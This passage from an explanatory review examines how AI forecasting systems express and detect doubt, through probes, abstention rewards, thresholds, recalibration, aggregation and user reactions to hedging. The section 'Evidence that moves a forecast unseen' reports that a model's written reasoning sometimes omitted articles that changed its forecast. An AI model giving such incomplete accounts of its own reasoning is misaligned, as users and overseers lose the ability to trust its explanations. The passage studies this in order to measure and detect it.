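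The general models look more promising, because their probes also ranked the answers better. But in some replies the reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which a probe could have picked up. Without those replies, the gain in AUROC for GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 0.099 to 0.055, with an interval that included zero. The gain for GLM-4.5-Air was 0.092 on the full set and 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) without those replies. So at least one general model contained information about its forecasts that its stated confidence did not reflect. EF-8B's training on outcomes may have already taught it to include such information in its stated confidence.

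The probes may partly be detecting whether the articles in the prompt offer a plausible answer. EF-8B was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26–33% of the time when they did not, so a probe that detected only this would do quite well. Such a probe would be useful for finding knowledge gaps, but it wouldn't help distinguish between two forecasts that rest on equally good articles.

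### Evidence that moves a forecast unseen

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning shows what a forecast depends on. They took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of these, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. In a second test, they added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

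Across both tests, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of the 1,792 cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, it did so 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong. Some of the 107 shifts may be chance, because each figure is an average of only three runs. If the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of six points, about 31% of comparisons would pass the five-point mark even if the article had no influence. The actual share was 35%. The probe's scores came from the same runs, so they would have followed those chance shifts too.

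The 84% also measures agreement with the model's forecast, not with the outcome. It shows that the probe tracks what changes the forecast, including some influences that the explanation omits. A user could check whether an article affected the forecast by deleting it and asking again.

### Forecasts fixed before the reasoning

Probes that read EF-8B's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues then forced EF-32B, a larger model from the same family, to answer with its reasoning left empty. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning. Ranking the questions by its average confidence also gave nearly the same order either way (rank correlation 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports a similar pattern for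 models that choose actions, where probes detected the decision before the reasoning began.

If the forecast is mostly settled before the reasoning begins, doubts in the reasoning may do little to change it. When EF-32B's forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. The right answer was usually missing from the candidates the model rated as likely, which left no better answer to switch to in those cases.

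The forced answers also gave an easily computed warning sign, which was how widely the model spread its probability over the candidates. The researchers divided the questions into thirds by this spread. The forced answer was right 54% of the time in the third where the model most favoured one candidate, 35% in the middle third and 9% in the third where the probability was most scattered. They suggest searching for more articles in the last group, though they did not test this. They also say reasoning barely helps in that group, but it added four points there, the same as in the middle third.

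### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A developer can also train the model itself to abstain. One method, R-Tuning, tests the model on a set of questions, finds those it gets wrong, and trains it on examples that answer these with an expression of uncertainty. Newer methods use reinforcement learning and give each reply a reward. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

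p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

This is above zero only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 1, as in the reward used by a method called TruthRL, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With c = 3 it should answer when p is above 75%, and with c = 9 when p is above 90%. With c = 0 a wrong answer has no penalty, so the model should always guess. The scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, with its threshold τ, is the same rule on a different scale, with c = τ/(1 − τ).

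If a model treats its favoured side of a yes/no question as its answer, this reward would teach it to decline forecasts close to 50%, whether or not they are trustworthy. With c = 3, a model that learned this perfectly would decline every forecast between 25% and 75%, so its admissions would add no information to the probability. The 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline unpredictable events was trained for a similar purpose. To teach a model to flag untrustworthy forecasts, the reward would have to depend on whether similar forecasts had matched outcomes in the past.

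Models also don't follow the threshold closely in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of TruthRL in which abstaining earned 0.5, 0 or −0.5. By the same algebra, these versions should answer when their chance of being right is above 75%, 50% and 25% respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the three versions differed by less than five percentage points in the share of questions they answered. In the ninth, the version with the highest reward for abstaining answered the most questions, 45.5% against 38.2% for the lowest.

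Terven and colleagues describe one possible reason. The training compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. If every reply is an answer, raising τ lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so the same replies are reinforced as before. The penalty can push the model towards "I don't know" only if the model already gives that reply some of the time.

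### Training against a confidence threshold

The alternative is to let the model answer every question, then withhold the answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches using three models and three sets of factual questions, setting the threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions. The table gives the average error rate among the questions answered, with confidence scores from a probe.

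| Trained method | Its own error rate | Threshold, starting model | Threshold, model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, did worse than a threshold on the model they started from. TruthRL did better than that threshold, mainly because its training had also improved the answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave the thresholded model ordinary training for accuracy, it matched or slightly outperformed TruthRL. Across all three versions of TruthRL, the threshold had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That lead came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average.

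The results of Terven and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their separate component for choosing which answers to release let through answers to 30.9% of trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. One of their models trained to abstain answered 31.0%, and 25.7% of its answers were wrong. The component had a training budget of 2,000 questions and the model had 504, so the 11-point gap can't be attributed to the method alone.

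At equal coverage, then, a threshold on a well-trained model does at least as well as teaching the model to abstain, and the developer can move the threshold later. Neither study included forecasts, but a forecasting service could take a similar approach by training one model for accuracy and fitting a separate score to its past errors.

### Access and new kinds of question

A probe needs the model's activations. Anyone can read these in an open model, but users of a commercial chatbot depend on the developer to run the probe and show them the result. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains a reasoning model to state the confidence that a calibrated probe would have given, so users no longer need the probe. Sarfati and colleagues propose the same training for forecasting models and ask whether it would damage the signal that the probes read.

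Every probe also needs to be tested again on new material. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) finds that probes carry over well between question sets that are unanswerable for the same reason, but in conversations with several turns, its probes did no better than a classifier based on the user's words. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that activations from early in the reasoning add little across questions after controlling for question difficulty, although they can still separate two answers to the same question.

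Forecasting probes face the same problem. On questions from the news outlet Al Jazeera, the ECE of the EF-8B probe rose from 0.044 to 0.140, about three times what a user relying on the original figure would have expected. The model's stated confidence was still worse, at 0.178. A developer would need resolved questions from each new field to check the probe, and would have to refit it whenever further training changed the model. Training the GLM-4.5-Air probe used 3,945 resolved questions, far more than most fields of forecasting produce in a year.

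## What forecasting systems do with doubt

Builders of systems for forecasting tournaments usually average several forecasts, adjust the result with a formula fitted to past outcomes, and limit how close it can come to 0% or 100%. These methods require neither a probe nor an admission of ignorance. They treat every forecast of 90% alike, so they can make a system more accurate on average without showing which forecasts to distrust.

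### Averaging, recalibration and capping

A model that answers the same question twice may find different articles and give 70% the first time and 90% the second. Averaging the two forecasts improves the expected score whatever happens. If f̄ is the average of several forecasts fᵢ, and y is the outcome, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The last term, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) calls a diversity term, is never negative. If the event happens, the forecasts of 70% and 90% have an average Brier score of 0.05, while their average, 80%, scores 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.65 and 0.64. But if every run gives 90%, averaging changes nothing, even when 90% is badly wrong.

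*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 498 ForecastBench questions, one randomly chosen run scored 0.1182, and the average of the forecasts from ten runs scored 0.1140. By the formula, a typical run's forecast was six or seven percentage points from the average. The median forecast scored about as well as the average.

Metaculus surveyed 39 builders after its autumn 2025 bot tournament, and 86% of the prize winners among them said they combined several forecasts. This doesn't show that combining forecasts helped them win. The winners also made about four times as many calls to a model per question as the other builders.

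Recalibration with a logistic formula, often called Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

ln[f′/(1 − f′)] = a · ln[f/(1 − f)] + b,

where f is the original forecast, f′ is the corrected one, and past outcomes usually determine a and b. With b = 0, a value of a above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards 50%. At a = 1.73, a forecast of 90% becomes 98%. At a = 0.6, it becomes 79%.

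When Metaculus applied this correction to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both statistically significant gains. These results come from scored forecasts, not builders' survey answers. The gain on yes/no questions is nearly twice the 0.0085 improvement from the useful flag in the earlier example.

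The right correction varies between systems. Alur and colleagues found that their models were too cautious, and fixing *a* at 1.73 improved the score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* found overconfidence. Averaging may explain part of the difference. If ten runs each find only some of the evidence for an event, each may give 80%, and their average will also be 80%, even though all the evidence together would justify 95%.

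A correction can also fail on questions from a new source. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Platt scaling was fitted on data from Metaculus and Polymarket. On later questions from those platforms, it cut Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.104 to 0.034. On questions from Kalshi, it raised the ECE of another model, Qwen3-32B, from 0.097 to 0.148.

A cap replaces any forecast above, say, 95% with 95%, and any below 5% with 5%. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, lowering a forecast from 99% to 95% loses about 4 points if the event happens and gains about 161 if it doesn't. The cap therefore raises the average score of 99% forecasts if more than 2.5% of them turn out wrong.

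Among the prize winners in the survey, capping correlated with tournament score more strongly than any other practice did (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). The published percentages imply that 7 of the top 15 winners used caps, against 4 of the other 14, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The correlation is somewhat better evidence, but the strongest of many correlations tends to be exaggerated, and builders who use caps may also be careful in other ways.

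### Near-certainty about a misread question

A cap limits the damage from unawareness but does not detect it. Builders in the Metaculus tournaments have repeatedly described bots that mistook an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain forecast. In the tram line example, a bot could read in September that a committee had approved the plan and forecast 99%, although the full council will not vote until December. The bot would probably not include an admission of ignorance with this forecast, since it has treated the answer as known.

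About two-thirds of the prize winners reviewed their bots' logs, and such reviews also turned up confused dates and misread units. One well-placed bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. The five best bots in the autumn tournament beat a simple baseline by 5–11 points per question, so that loss equals what one of them would gain on average over 7 to 16 questions. The fault may have been in the bot's code, in which case the model could not have warned anyone. These accounts don't show how often such errors happen.

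A live test by Alur and colleagues in August 2025 shows more systematically how missing news can affect forecasts. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days, their system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. Without search, the system must have made many confident forecasts that were wrong, although 64 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

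A simple rule in the code could catch some of these errors. For example, a bot could check whether the question's closing date has passed, and lower any forecast above 97% unless it has a dated source showing the event has happened. Builders recommend an explicit check for open questions, but their advice is based on experience rather than a controlled test.

### Disagreement between runs

Alur and colleagues' system uses disagreement to decide what to search for next. Ten agents research a question separately, and each can run its own searches. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning and searches for facts that could settle their disagreements. If three agents write that the council has already voted and seven write that it has not, the supervisor can look for the council's minutes. The supervisor then makes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction.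 If that confidence is high, the system uses the new forecast. Otherwise, it keeps the average of the ten agents' forecasts.

This method scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1140 for the plain average. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts but could not search scored 0.1168, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. The benefit seems to come from the extra search, not a second opinion. But an improvement of 0.0015 on about 500 questions could be chance. Recalibrating the plain average gave 0.1076, the same score reported for the complete system, so these figures don't show what the supervisor adds after recalibration.

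A low confidence rating from the supervisor works rather like an admission of ignorance, because it cancels the change. The published scores compare whole methods, so they can't show whether the cancelled changes were worse than the ones the system kept.

Using disagreement between runs to flag doubtful forecasts takes more computation than using admissions of ignorance, because it requires several full forecasts instead of one sentence. A system that already averages ten runs, however, can measure disagreement without running any more. Disagreement also depends less on how a model usually phrases its answers, and in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, the spread between runs tracked errors better than the models' own confidence ratings did. Unstable reasoning, different search results and different interpretations of the wording can all cause disagreement, but the spread alone doesn't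 show which one did. An admission can identify the missing fact or the unclear word, which the system can use to decide what to do next.

Disagreement may also mark hard questions instead of bad forecasts. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of quarterly price changes, mostly for shares, from the platform he works for. Each forecast averaged the outputs of Gemini models run with seven sets of instructions. The average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 21.1 in the quarter with the most. But the error of a rule that always predicts no change rose almost identically, from 9.9 to 21.2 points. Prices that moved more were harder for any method to forecast, and past volatility could have been used to predict this difficulty without any model.

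The test could hardly have shown anything else, because the typical forecast was only about three points from zero, and a forecast that close to "no change" must have nearly the same error as the "no change" rule. Still, the comparison shows why high error among disputed forecasts is not enough reason to distrust them. The same caution applies to probabilities, because runs can differ more near 50%, where even calibrated forecasts have poor Brier scores.

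The supervisor misses errors that all the runs share, because they give it no disagreement to investigate. The repeated runs that Liptay and colleagues examined often landed on the wrong side of 50% together. An admission such as "I found no council records after May" could in principle expose a shared gap even if no run found the notice that withdrew the tram plan, but the model would still have to detect that the records are missing.

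Using models from different companies may only partly solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without a search tool. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with noise.

Surprising outcomes may explain part of that correlation, as with Li, Li and Cong's Polymarket questions. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the questions the models answered, about half the models' average of 0.175, so surprising outcomes could account for a correlation of roughly 0.5. The rest suggests that the models made the same mistakes or lacked the same information. Some of these older models may have known the outcomes from training, but the correlation was almost the same without the questions where that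 seemed likely.

### Taking one forecast of 90% through the steps

Suppose a forecasting service asks a model about the tram line and gets 90%. In a separate run, the service first asks why the answer might be unknown, then asks for a number, and chooses its next step based on the reply.

| Reason in the reply | What the service does with the 90% |
|---|---|
| "Approve" is unclear | Asks the user which meaning she intends, or gives 97% if a committee's recommendation counts and 60% if only the full council's vote does |
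| A recent decision may be missing | Searches for it, then forecasts again: near 0% if the council has withdrawn the plan, near 100% if it has voted yes |
| The council has not decided | Keeps 90%, unless past outcomes show that forecasts with this admission need shrinking |
| The service cannot resolve the doubt, and a wrong number could do serious harm | Withholds the number from the user but keeps it for scoring |

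Asking a model first whether an answer can be known is meant to sort forecasts by the kind of doubt, and the case for it is indirect. In the experiment with unpredictable stock prices, this question sharply reduced how often models answered, so the service must require a number as well. The question is unlikely to improve the forecast by itself. The blogger accelxr notes in *Automated Oracle* that none of the 38 prompts Schoenegger and colleagues tested significantly improved accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons.

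Clarifying an ambiguous question makes sense because a system that misreads the question will forecast something the user didn't ask about. Nan and colleagues found that clearer wording made repeated answers more consistent, but they did not test forecasts.

Searching has the best support, including the live test by Alur and colleagues. But that test compared searching on every question with searching on none, so it doesn't show that an admission picks out the questions where a search would help most. Searching also helps only if the model uses what it finds. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) gave small open models news articles about Metaculus questions and compared the changes in their forecasts with those of human forecasters. The models often changed their forecasts too little or inconsistently. Larger models may do better,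 but the service should check how much the forecast moves after a decisive article. If an article reports that the council has withdrawn the plan and the forecast falls only from 90% to 80%, the search found the answer but the model made too little use of it.

Shrinking a forecast requires a record of how earlier forecasts turned out. If 60 earlier forecasts near 90% came with the same kind of admission and 45 of them came true, the service could lower the new one to about 75%. With only 60 outcomes, the standard error is nearly six points, so a smaller cut would also be reasonable. In the Metaculus survey, winners who carefully calculated base rates tended to score higher (correlation 0.38), but this is also only a correlation and doesn't show that flagged forecasts should move towards the base rate.

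Withholding forecasts has the weakest support. When Schoenegger and colleagues let models decline questions, the models were no more accurate on the ones they still answered. A service could judge the evidence instead of relying on the model's admission. accelxr describes a benchmark called PROPHET, which uses a statistical filter to remove questions that the available articles can't help to answer. A service could try a similar filter, but it would need to test whether the forecasts it removed were unreliable.

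Whatever the service does, it should record the original 90%, the admission and its reason, any search, and the final forecast, so that it can later test the flag and each step against outcomes. It should also keep the flag when it recalibrates. A general correction as strong as Alur and colleagues' would raise the doubtful 90% to 98%, which would make the forecast worse if flagged events happen only 75% of the time. Once the service has enough outcomes, it can fit a separate correction for flagged forecasts.

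### How people respond to hedged answers

Users may react to a model's admission of ignorance before anyone has checked whether it is informative. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people in the United States questions about the capitals of little-known countries and just the opening words of a chatbot's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. After "I don't know, maybe it's", one participant (4%) relied on the answer. After a plain opening such as "It's", about 86% did, almost as many as after expressions of certainty.

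The figures for single phrases are rough. Nobody relied on an answer that began "I am not confident, maybe it's", but 20% did when "I am" became "I'm". This noise is far too small to explain the overall gap between hedged and plain answers. But the gap may not carry over fully to forecasting. The participants could look up a capital without penalty, whereas nobody can look up the result of a vote that has not taken place. The participants also saw no probability, and people might respond differently to "I don't know, but I'd say 90%".

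Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which people saw full answers, scored points and learned after each question whether the chatbot had been right. When the chatbot always hedged its wrong answers and worded its right ones confidently, people soon learned to use the wording almost perfectly. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Over the remaining 30, when the wording was reliable again, this group made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had instead seen five hedged right answers. With 25 people in each group, this is modest evidence that confident wrong answers do more lasting damage than hedged right ones.

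Training may discourage models from hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model, a program that scores replies so that developers can train a chatbot to give higher-scoring ones. Plain answers scored 4.0 on average, confident ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. This was an early system, and newer training methods may treat hedges differently.

If people read forecasts as they read these answers, they would give nearly full trust to a 99% forecast based on a misread question, and might give almost none to a sound 90% forecast that came with "nobody can know". With a more specific note, such as "90%, but I found no council records after May", the resident would at least know what to check before she rents the shop. An experiment that shows people the probability and the reason together could test whether such notes improve their decisions.
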